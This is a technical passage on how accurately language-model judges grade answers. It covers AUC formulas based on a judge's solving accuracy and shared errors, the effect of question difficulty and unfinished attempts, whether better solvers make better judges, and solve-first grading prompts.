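2. When the judge's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers.
3. The judge accepts a response if it matches the judge's own answer and rejects it otherwise.

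Such a judge accepts a correct response whenever its own answer is right, so with probability *c*. To accept a wrong response, it has to be wrong itself, with probability 1 − *c*, and also land on the same one of the *k* − 1 wrong answers. Its false accept rate is therefore (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1). For a yes-or-no verdict, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so

AUC = ½ (*c* + 1 − (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1)) = ½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1)).

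Suppose a judge solves 62.6% of a set of four-option questions. It will accept 62.6% of the correct responses and 12.5% of the wrong ones (a third of 37.4%), which gives an AUC of 0.751. With free-text answers, there are so many possible wrong answers that two rarely match, so the false accept rate falls to about zero and AUC becomes (1 + *c*) / 2, or 0.813 for the same judge.

| Solving accuracy | Two options | Four options | Ten options | Free text |
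|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

AUC is above 0.5 only if *c* is above 1/*k*, the accuracy of a random guess. A judge that gets four-option questions right 25% of the time is as likely to agree with any given wrong option as with the right one, so its agreement is no evidence that an answer is correct.

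The top row of the table also describes a single question that the judge always gets wrong. The judge rejects every correct response. If the question has four options, the judge also accepts a third of the wrong responses, so its AUC is 0.33 and reversing its verdicts would make them more accurate. If the question takes a free-text answer, the judge rejects every response and its AUC is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference in their 2025 experiments. Judges' balanced accuracy was below 50% on hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, while the stronger judges levelled off at around 65% on hard maths problems.

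Real judges are noisier than the model assumes. Chen and colleagues prove that random noise in a judge's scores moves AUC towards 0.5 but never past it. They therefore treat the formula as an upper bound on AUC that they do not expect judges to reach.

### When the judge makes the same mistake as the response

The second assumption is the least realistic, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. The shared-error rate, written *s*, can take its place. A judge that grades by matching has a false accept rate of exactly *s*, so

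AUC = (1 + *c* − *s*) / 2.

The same expression gives the judge's accuracy in pairwise grading, where it sees one correct and one wrong response. With probability *c*, the judge's own answer matches the correct response and it picks correctly. With probability *s*, its answer matches the wrong response and it picks wrongly. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c* − *s*) / 2, which simplifies to (1 + *c* − *s*) / 2. With *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2, the judge picks the correct response 70% of the time.

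A judge now beats chance only if *c* is greater than *s*. The two parts of the shared-error rate are how often the judge is also wrong when the response is wrong, and how often the two wrong answers then match. Separating them is useful because two models can share errors by failing the same questions or by tending to give the same wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026) make a similar split when comparing 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*.

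Under the re-solving model, two wrong answers match with probability 1/(*k* − 1), but the real figure is much higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this probability for every pair of models on two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and HuggingFace's leaderboard for open models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

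| Source | Models compared | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models on Helm, four options | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 models on HuggingFace, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |

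Ding's samples are tiny, and the result for Opus 4.7 could be chance. But a larger test of recent models produced a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure describes whole groups of failing models, so it is not directly comparable with the pairwise figures.

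These matches raise the solving accuracy a judge needs to beat chance. If two wrong answers match with probability *m*, then on a given question *s* = *m*(1 − *c*), and *c* must be above *m* / (1 + *m*). With four options and evenly spread errors, this threshold is 25%, but it rises to 37.5% at the 60% match rate from Helm. On the HuggingFace questions, it rises from 11% to 30%. Weak judges lose the most AUC. At the Helm rate, a judge that solves 40% of four-option questions drops from 0.60 to 0.52, while one that solves 90% drops only from 0.93 to 0.92.

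Kim and colleagues also worked out what happens when a judge grades other models only by whether their answers match its own. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it shared some of their errors, and underrated models that were more accurate. It often graded models from its own company especially leniently.

### Does a judge from another company help?

Using a judge from a different company probably helps only a little. In the regressions by Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Pairs of more accurate models also gave matching wrong answers more often, even after controlling for which company built them.

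Newer judges also tend to make the same grading mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose between pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Across a wider set of frontier judges, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and small open judges was only 0.07, but the small judges were far less accurate.

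Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlated errors may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.36. Both models will then accept the same false claim 13% of the time. Reducing *ρ* to 0.26 lowers this to 11%, while keeping *ρ* at 0.36 and reducing one model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 9%. In the experiments, 15 open models evaluated true and false claims, and small classifiers extracted each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims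 that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A developer with labelled responses can directly measure the shared-error rate for a particular judge and graded model instead of relying on averages like these. The rate can differ between graded models, so a judge may be harsher on one model than on another that is equally accurate.

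### Why question difficulty inflates AUC

Because some questions are hard for everyone, pooled AUC can look too high even for a judge that follows the re-solving model exactly.

Suppose a set of free-text questions is half easy and half hard. The graded model gets 80% of the easy ones right and 20% of the hard ones, while the judge solves 90% and 30%. The judge's overall solving accuracy is 60%, so the formula gives an AUC of 0.80. But 80% of the correct responses are to easy questions, so the judge accepts 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of correct responses. It accepts no wrong ones, so its pooled AUC is 0.89.

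Chen and colleagues give the general result. Let *p* be the graded model's accuracy on a question and *c* the judge's solving accuracy on the same question, with averages *p̄* and *c̄*. Then

pooled AUC = AUC at *c̄* + ½ Cov(*p*, *c*) × (1/*p̄* − 1/((*k* − 1)(1 − *p̄*))).

Cov(*p*, *c*) is positive when the same questions are hard for both models. In the example, the covariance is 0.09 and the last bracket is 2, which gives the extra 0.09. The bracket is always positive for free-text answers, and for questions with four options it is positive as long as fewer than 75% of the responses are correct.

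Comparing only responses to the same question removes the inflation, because the question's difficulty is then constant. The resulting average gives more weight to questions with many correct–wrong pairs and excludes questions whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

Two studies tested how well a model's own signals predict whether its attempt is right, and they show how large the effect can be. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of the correct–wrong pairs behind a pooled AUC came from different questions. One confidence score had a pooled AUC of 0.799 but only 0.583 within questions. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a predictor that looks at the first few tokens of an attempt, and its AUC fell from 0.849 to 0.496, which is no better than chance. Bulut points out that with one attempt per question there are no same-question pairs,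 so nobody can tell the two effects apart. Measuring a judge this way therefore requires several responses to each question.

### Counting unfinished attempts

The formula also needs an accurate value for *c*. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions, Claude Sonnet's solving accuracy was 0.840 when Chen and colleagues left out attempts that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and 0.626 when they counted those attempts as failures. The two figures imply that Sonnet finished about three-quarters of the questions. Models tend to run out of tokens on questions they cannot solve, so the higher figure measures accuracy on an easier set. Using it would also raise the AUC ceiling from 0.751 to 0.893.

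The same choice changed the solving accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-flash, a reasoning model, from 94.8% to 73.0%. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 2.0 gave no usable response to 20.5% of a set of statistics questions, so the problem also occurs outside GPQA.

A model that doesn't finish an attempt may still be able to solve the question with more tokens. Bulut gave two small models more tokens on maths problems that they did not solve immediately. Ministral-3 3B solved none of them with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10% to 12%. It therefore makes sense to measure *c* with the same token limit that the judge will have when grading, and to report the share of unfinished attempts separately.

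When unfinished attempts count as failures, the formula treats them as wrong answers that might match a wrong response, but an attempt with no answer cannot match anything. Sonnet gave a wrong answer on only about 12% of the GPQA questions, which would make its shared-error rate about 4% if the errors were evenly spread. The general form then gives (1 + 0.626 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.793, so the supposed ceiling of 0.751 is a little too low for a judge that often fails to finish.

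Even 0.626 may be too high, because Sonnet could have seen some GPQA questions in training. It solved 54.7% of similar but newer questions from another benchmark, though part of that drop may reflect a difference between the two sets.

### How the formula did in tests

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on responses by Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, with Claude Sonnet as the main judge. Haiku gave 210 responses to five-option research mathematics questions, 360 to factual questions with free-text answers, and 198 to GPQA-Diamond questions. An answer key still decided which instructions the system kept, so the judge's scores could not affect which responses it saw later.

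| Questions | Judge | Solving accuracy | AUC ceiling | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 (same question) |
| Factual | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 (same question) |
| Factual | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 (same question) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

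Sonnet solved mathematics questions only slightly more often than the 20% expected from guessing, and its verdicts were no better than chance. It did much better on factual questions. Pooling those responses would have given an AUC of 0.855, so difficulty accounted for 0.12 of the apparent ability.

Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but graded the responses worse. One likely reason is that the responses came from Haiku itself. If both judges followed the re-solving model exactly, these AUCs would imply a shared-error rate of about 37% for Haiku and 10% for Sonnet. Noisier scores from Haiku could also explain the difference.

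Only Haiku on GPQA beat the ceiling, by 0.10. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that differences in question difficulty may have inflated the AUC, which they had to pool across questions because GPQA had only one response per question. But 71% of those responses were correct, close to the 75% at which this inflation disappears for four options. By their formula, difficulty could add at most 0.02, at least for a judge that only matches answers.

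Their second explanation, that reading a response may help Haiku solve a question it would otherwise fail, is more plausible. They suggest that a solving accuracy of 0.66 while grading would be enough, although the formula requires about 0.69. Unfinished attempts could also have made the ceiling too low, but correcting for them would raise it to at most 0.77, even if Haiku never gave a wrong answer. Sampling error may explain some of the rest, because only 57 of the responses were wrong.

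The researchers then repeated the test with four judges from other companies, using pooled AUC throughout. Each cell gives the judge's solving accuracy, followed by its AUC:

| Questions | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen-7B | MiMo-7B | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14%, 0.45 | 21%, 0.32 | 11%, 0.57 | 8%, 0.31 |
| Factual | 35%, 0.75 | 33%, 0.77 | 42%, 0.67 | 80%, 0.80 |
| GPQA | 37%, 0.48 | 26%, 0.55 | 42%, 0.47 | 73%, 0.76 |

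The broad pattern held, with all four judges grading mathematics poorly and factual answers reasonably well. DeepSeek-V4-flash is the most informative case because it graded well on GPQA, which it could mostly solve, and badly on mathematics. However, it left 75% of the mathematics questions unfinished, so its 8% solve rate is a lower limit. Random guesses on the unfinished questions would have raised that rate to about 23%, just above the threshold.

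The formula fits the details less well. Four of the 12 AUCs exceed the ceilings it gives for these solving accuracies. DeepSeek-8B and Qwen-7B exceed theirs on factual questions, where difficulty inflates pooled AUC considerably, and Qwen-7B slightly exceeds its ceiling on GPQA. MiMo-7B reached an AUC of 0.57 on mathematics, where its ceiling is 0.44, although it solved fewer questions than guessing would. DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B also had solving accuracies well above the 25% threshold on GPQA but still graded at about chance.

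### Letting the judge make the decisions

Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial in which the judge decided whether to keep each new version of the instructions. They compared its decisions with those based on an answer key and with random ones. A judge passed their screen if the confidence interval around its same-question AUC lay above 0.5. Here, a false accept means keeping a version that makes the agent worse, and a false reject means discarding one that makes it better.

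| Questions | Decision made by | Final score | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge that passed (AUC 0.735) | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge that failed (AUC 0.620) | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random choice | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed (AUC 0.425) | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
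| Mathematics | Random choice | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed the screen never kept a harmful version, which is the result Chen and colleagues emphasise. But it rejected so many improvements that its final score on factual questions was the lowest of the four, below random choice. They ran each factual condition only three times, and the ranges for this judge and random choice overlap, so more runs could easily reverse their order. On mathematics, the judge did clearly worse than random choice in both runs. The trial gives some reason to reject a judge that fails the screen, but little reason to expect good results from one that passes.

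### Where the model falls short

The evidence for the formula is thin because the main test has five combinations of judge and task, and only three of them use same-question comparisons. The formula also applies only to questions with a single right answer. This excludes essay questions, which have no fixed number of possible answers and can have two good answers that differ.

The re-solving model also ignores that a judge can check a response's reasoning, which can be easier than solving the question. Zhou and colleagues found that their judges tended to write their own solutions and compare them with the response. On harder problems, judges accepted fewer correct responses, but their ability to reject wrong ones did not change in any consistent way. The re-solving model predicts this for free-text answers, where a judge's failed solution will rarely match a wrong response. But the judge's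 own solution contained a mistake in only 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, so most had some other cause.

Answer matching also poorly explains why judges miss so many errors by strong models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it graded only by matching, it would have had to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B on the other 83%. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and often carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Qwen2.5-72B probably accepted many of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions because their reasoning looked sound.

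## Choosing a judge by its solving score

Developers publish benchmark scores for nearly every new model, so someone choosing a judge usually knows how well each candidate solves problems. Scores for judging are harder to find. Picking the best solver works if models that solve more problems also judge more accurately. Whether they do is a separate question from whether a particular judge is more accurate on the problems it solves than on the ones it fails, and the two questions can have quite different answers.

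### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues tested four models from 2024 as both solvers and judges, using the questions from JudgeBench, their set of 350 response pairs. Each pair contains a right and a wrong response from GPT-4o to the same hard question. The pairs cover 154 exam questions, 98 reasoning problems, 56 maths problems and 42 programming-contest problems. Automatic checkers sometimes fail a correct response because of its formatting, so the researchers also had a second model check each response and dropped those on which it disagreed with the checker.

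Both responses in a pair come from the same model and read alike, so a judge gains little by preferring the more polished one. GPT-4o picked the correct response in 50.9% of pairs when it only had to state a preference, and in 56.6% when the prompt told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe the lower score as no better than random guessing, but that depends on how the judge guesses. A judge sees each pair in both orders and must pick the correct response each time, so coin flips would score 25%, while an arbitrary preference that never changed would score 50%. If GPT-4o changed its verdict on a fifth of the pairs when the order was swapped, it was right on 64% of the rest. Some older judges trained specifically for grading scored about what coin flips would, such as JudgeLM-7B at 25.1%.

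The next table compares how accurately the four models solve problems with how accurately they judge answers after writing their own. Each cell gives solving accuracy, then judging accuracy.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61%, 62% | 62%, 66% | 61%, 66% | 88%, 64% | 65%, 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48%, 56% | 63%, 54% | 68%, 70% | 67%, 50% | 58%, 57% |
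| GPT-4o | 49%, 51% | 53%, 54% | 59%, 75% | 74%, 60% | 55%, 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33%, 49% | 43%, 43% | 38%, 64% | 64%, 26% | 40%, 47% |

(The published table appears to have Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths the wrong way round, because neither matches a whole number of questions. They are swapped back here.)

Overall solving and judging scores correlate at 0.99, but with only four models this mostly reflects Claude scoring highest on both and Gemini lowest. Each overall judging score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the test cannot show whether Llama or GPT-4o is the better judge.

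The scoring rule helps explain why the two overall scores are so close. A judge that picks whichever response matches its own answer will be right in both orders on every question it solves. When its answer matches neither response, it has to guess, and it will be right in both orders only a quarter of the time. Its judging score will therefore be slightly above its solving score.

Coding was the exception, with all four models scoring 14 to 38 percentage points higher at solving problems than at judging them. Tan and colleagues conclude that code is harder to evaluate. One likely reason is that a program has no final answer to compare. Two correct programs can look very different, so the judge has to work out by reading whether each one would pass the tests. With 42 pairs, a 14-point gap is only six pairs, but every model's gap was in the same direction.

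In coding, the four models ranked in the same order as solvers and as judges, so a solving score can identify the best judge even when it greatly overstates how well that model judges code. In maths, the models did better as judges than as solvers, but their order changed, with GPT-4o ranking third as a solver and first as a judge.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how much it reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, scored 70.6% as a judge on its low-effort setting and 80.9% on high. A solving score measured at high effort may be a poor guide to how accurately the same model judges at low effort to save money.

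### Pairs built from one model's mixed results

JudgeBench puts the model that wrote its responses at a disadvantage because it keeps only questions which that model answered both correctly and incorrectly. Suppose the model always solves 90 out of 100 questions and gets each of the other ten right half the time. Only those ten are kept, so the model solves 95% of the original questions but about 50% of the test. Another model that also solves 95% of the original questions, but struggles with different ones, might solve nearly all ten.

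To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, so it judged the second set more accurately than Claude did.

Claude's score fell 19.5 points on the new set, partly because it was judging its own pairs and partly because those pairs are harder. They must be harder in general, because GPT-4o also scored lower on them even though it was no longer judging its own. If judging its own pairs lowers each model's score by the same amount, the two changes imply that this disadvantage accounts for about 8 points of Claude's fall and the extra difficulty for about 11. It makes sense to leave the model that wrote the responses out of any comparison of judges on pairs like these.

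The selection also removes every question that GPT-4o always or never solves. JudgeBench therefore contains mostly questions of medium difficulty for models of that generation, where solving and judging are most closely linked.

### How the link changes with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on 12 benchmarks, with a total of 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Each model answered every question 64 times. They measured a question's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across all the models. The judges then graded eight responses per question from each model, four correct and four wrong where possible.

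Over all questions, balanced accuracy rose with solving accuracy in nearly a straight line. The pattern changed when the researchers looked at each level of difficulty separately:

- **Medium questions**, which models got right 40% to 50% of the time on average, had a near-linear link with a correlation above 0.9.
- **Hard questions** (10% to 30%) had a weaker link. In maths, judging improved at first and then levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%. On knowledge and reasoning questions, it hardly improved at all, and on reasoning questions it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.
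- **Easy questions** (80% to 90%) also had a weaker overall correlation. Judging improved steadily until solving accuracy reached about 90%, after which small gains in solving brought large gains in judging.

The judges' own solving errors account for 39.1% of the false rejects on hard problems. A judge that avoided those errors might still make the other 61%, which suggests a rough limit on what better solving can achieve.

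The researchers also compared GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters on maths responses, measuring how much the share of correct responses rose when they kept only those the judge accepted. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the hardest and easiest problems, and when strong models had written the responses. In those cases neither judge raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points. Using a better solver therefore helped least on hard problems and strong models' responses, where developers most need a good judge.

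Current models can solve many problems that counted as hard in this study, so the same pattern would presumably appear on harder problems today.

### When the best solver is not the best judge

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight open models on three sets of maths problems: GSM8K, AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice problems) and the harder levels of MATH (competition problems). The models also judged pairs of responses, deciding whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. The table gives each model's solving accuracy, then its judging accuracy on pairs with exactly one correct response. Picking one of the four verdicts at random would score 25% on these pairs.

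| Model | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95%, 64% | 84%, 57% | 74%, 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93%, 77% | 83%, 69% | 64%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93%, 78% | 79%, 66% | 47%, 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88%, 56% | 75%, 47% | 60%, 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86%, 52% | 67%, 44% | 39%, 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81%, 58% | 62%, 54% | 31%, 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72%, 59% | 62%, 53% | 21%, 61% |
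| Gemma 2 2B | 38%, 28% | 27%, 24% | 7%, 23% |

Qwen 2.5 72B was the best solver on all three sets but only the third-best judge on each. Anyone who chose it for its solving score would have lost 9 to 14 points of judging accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B solved far fewer MATH problems than Qwen but was a slightly better judge on that set.

Solving scores did identify the worst judge, Gemma 2 2B, which was very poor at both solving and judging. On MATH, the correlation between the two is 0.73 across the eight models, but it drops to 0.48 without Gemma 2 2B. A high correlation may therefore depend largely on weak models that nobody would consider using as judges.

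Stephan and colleagues also report that solving scores explain 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy. However, they fitted this relationship separately for each judge, using both the judge's scores and those of the models it graded. The result shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on whose responses it grades, but is little help in identifying the best judge.

Judges tended to side with the stronger model even when it was wrong. On MATH, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict on 94.6% of pairs in which Qwen 2.5 14B was right and Gemma 2 2B was wrong, but on only 14.5% of pairs in which Gemma 2 2B was right and Llama's own answer was wrong. This may be because better models write more convincingly. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone, which supports this explanation. But always predicting "both correct"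 would have matched about half of the verdicts, so style can explain only some of them.

A model that is good at solving problems may be more useful for answering them than for judging other models' answers. When the judge model also answered the problem, the majority answer among it and the two original models was, on average, at least as accurate as the response the judge picked.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges and shows that accuracy on one judging task may not carry over to another. When giving brief verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 95.9% of the time on maths but only 58.7% on general reasoning, even though it had the correct answers to both. Phi-4 was the best of the 16 at marking answers correct or incorrect, but came ninth at scoring the quality of conversations. The study doesn't test the link between solving and judging, because it gave the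 judges the correct answers and did not compare their grading with their own solving scores.

### Judging responses from the same family

A better solver may also be more likely to accept wrong responses from itself and closely related models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families judge responses on nine benchmarks. Better solvers generally judged more accurately. But they also had higher false accept rates when grading their own responses or those of other models in their family, and slightly lower rates when grading responses from other families.

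Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong responses from models whose solutions resembled their own. Another likely reason is that the few mistakes a strong solver still makes tend to be ones it makes repeatedly, so it may well make them again when it checks its own work.

A strong solver can accept all its own responses and still score well on accuracy as a judge, because most of those responses are correct. Lu and colleagues therefore measure a judge's "gain", which is the share of accepted responses that are correct minus the share of all responses that are correct. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are correct, and a judge accepts 76 of those and 12 of the wrong ones. Then 86.4% of the accepted responses are correct, a gain of 6.4 points. Better solvers had larger gains when they judged responses from other model families, but not when they judged their own.

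Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, compared a stronger judge with self-judging directly. Small open models answered each maths or science problem four times. When their answers disagreed, a judge examined them and could replace the majority answer. With the same prompt and the same answers, only the judge changed:

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
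|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger separate model | +5.0 points | +5.9 points | +3.5 points |
| The model that wrote the answers | −3.3 points | −2.3 points | −2.2 points |

The figures show the change in accuracy compared with taking the majority answer. The stronger judge had an advantage because it had helped select some of the problems, which were altered versions of existing ones. On the original problems alone, it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. But it was a different model as well as a better solver, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from its solving ability.

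Agrawal and colleagues also give a condition for when a judge should overrule a majority. If an answer with *v* votes is correct with probability *p*, its odds are *ρ*(*v*) = *p* / (1 − *p*). Let Λ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer divided by the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Preferring an answer with *v*₁ votes over the majority answer with *v*₂ votes requires

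Λ > *ρ*(*v*₂) / *ρ*(*v*₁).

Suppose an answer with three votes is right 75% of the time and an answer with one vote is right 25% of the time. Their odds of being right are 3 and 1/3, a ratio of 9, so Λ must be above 9. If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, its false accept rate must then be below about 11%. Two judges with the same solving score could easily have false accept rates on opposite sides of that limit.

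### Strong links across models, weak links across questions

Lin and colleagues found that better solvers were usually better judges, but also that solving a question had only a small partial correlation with judging it correctly. *S2J* makes a similar pair of observations: *S2J* (2025) found that stronger solvers judged better, yet often misjudged problems they could solve. These results are compatible, as an invented example shows. Three judges each grade 100 responses, one per question, with the same mix of correct and wrong responses on solved and unsolved questions:

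| Judge | Questions solved | Right verdicts, solved | Right verdicts, unsolved | Judging accuracy | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 59% | 0.10 |
| B | 60 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 71% | 0.11 |
| C | 80 | 68 of 80 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 83% | 0.11 |

Across the three judges, judging accuracy rises by 12 points for every 20 extra questions solved, so the correlation between solving and judging is exactly 1. But within each judge, the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is only about 0.1.

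Most of the difference between the judges would remain if they solved the same number of questions. If judge A could solve 80 questions but kept its accuracy of 65% on solved questions and 55% on unsolved ones, its judging accuracy would rise only from 59% to 63%. Judge C reaches 83% because it grades both solved and unsolved questions more accurately. In real models, larger size and better training could improve both solving and judging, even if the judge never used its own answer.

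The correlation across models helps to choose a judge, and in this example the best solver is the right choice. The correlation across questions helps to decide which of a judge's verdicts to trust. It helps little here, because judge C is more accurate on questions it fails to solve than judge A is on questions it solves.

Some wrong answers also mislead nearly every judge. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Changing the judge may improve the average score without helping much with answers like these.

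### Using solving scores to make a shortlist

General benchmark scores can work well for narrowing a long list of models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", an alternative to judges that generate text. Their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. Across 12 of the models, scores on a general leaderboard with no judging tasks had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on three judging benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.89 without one model family, whose leaderboard scores were for later versions than those tested. For a second leaderboard, the correlation was 0.95 across nine models and 0.78 without that family.

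The solving score should come from questions like the ones the judge will grade. Lu and colleagues found that judging accuracy was higher relative to solving accuracy on maths and logic puzzles than on knowledge questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A solving score on one type of task could therefore poorly predict judging accuracy on the other.

Among strong candidates, the prompt can matter more than the model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models grade proofs for Olympiad-level problems. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the prompt could lower GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between those two models. They did not measure how many of the problems each judge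 could solve, but frontier models are generally much better than small ones at solving such problems, so their large advantage in solving probably gave them only a fairly small advantage in judging.

On average, the small models' false accept rate was 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while the two groups' false reject rates differed by only 1.1 points. A developer who plans to use the judge in training might therefore still prefer the larger model.

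A solving score also doesn't show how strict a judge is, and strictness can vary with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes frontier models made when checking work against lists of requirements. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, but more permissive on research tasks, where it often accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 remained strict on research tasks. These models can make quite different mistakes even when their overall scores are similar.

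The final choice between a few good solvers therefore requires enough labelled responses from the models the judge will grade. Suppose one judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and another on 70. If they graded separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 10 ± 12 points, so the second judge could still be better. With 400 pairs each, the interval would be about 10 ± 6 points. Having both judges grade the same pairs usually narrows it further, because they tend to misjudge the same pairs.

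## Having the judge solve the problem before it grades

A judge that can solve a question doesn't always use that ability when it grades. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, judges often accepted wrong responses to questions they had solved. Solve-first judging is meant to fix this by giving the judge its own answer to compare with the response. But a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject correct responses that it might otherwise have accepted.

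### Three ways to solve first

The simplest method adds an instruction to the grading prompt. The judge sees the question and the response together, writes its own solution and then compares the two:

> Work out the answer to this question yourself, step by step. Then compare your answer with the response below. Finish with "correct" or "incorrect".

This takes only one call, but the judge has the response in front of it while it solves the problem.

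An own-answer reference avoids this by splitting the work into two calls:

1. Send the judge the question alone and save its solution.
2. Start a new call that contains the question, the saved solution and the response.
3. Ask for a verdict.

The prompt for the new call could be:

> Below are a question, a reference solution and a response. Compare the final answer in the response with the one in the reference. Explain any difference, then finish with "correct" or "incorrect".

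The judge can still overrule the reference, and the wording of its instructions probably affects how readily it does so. Krumdick and colleagues told judges to trust the reference, while Lin and colleagues told theirs to solve the question again and compare the response with both their own answer and the reference.

Commit-first judging removes this freedom. The judge sees only the question and has to give a final answer in a fixed format, which a program records. The judge then sees the response and decides only whether the two answers match:

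> Your final answer was 3. The final answer in the response is below. Reply "match" if the two are equivalent and "no match" if they are not. Do not change your answer.

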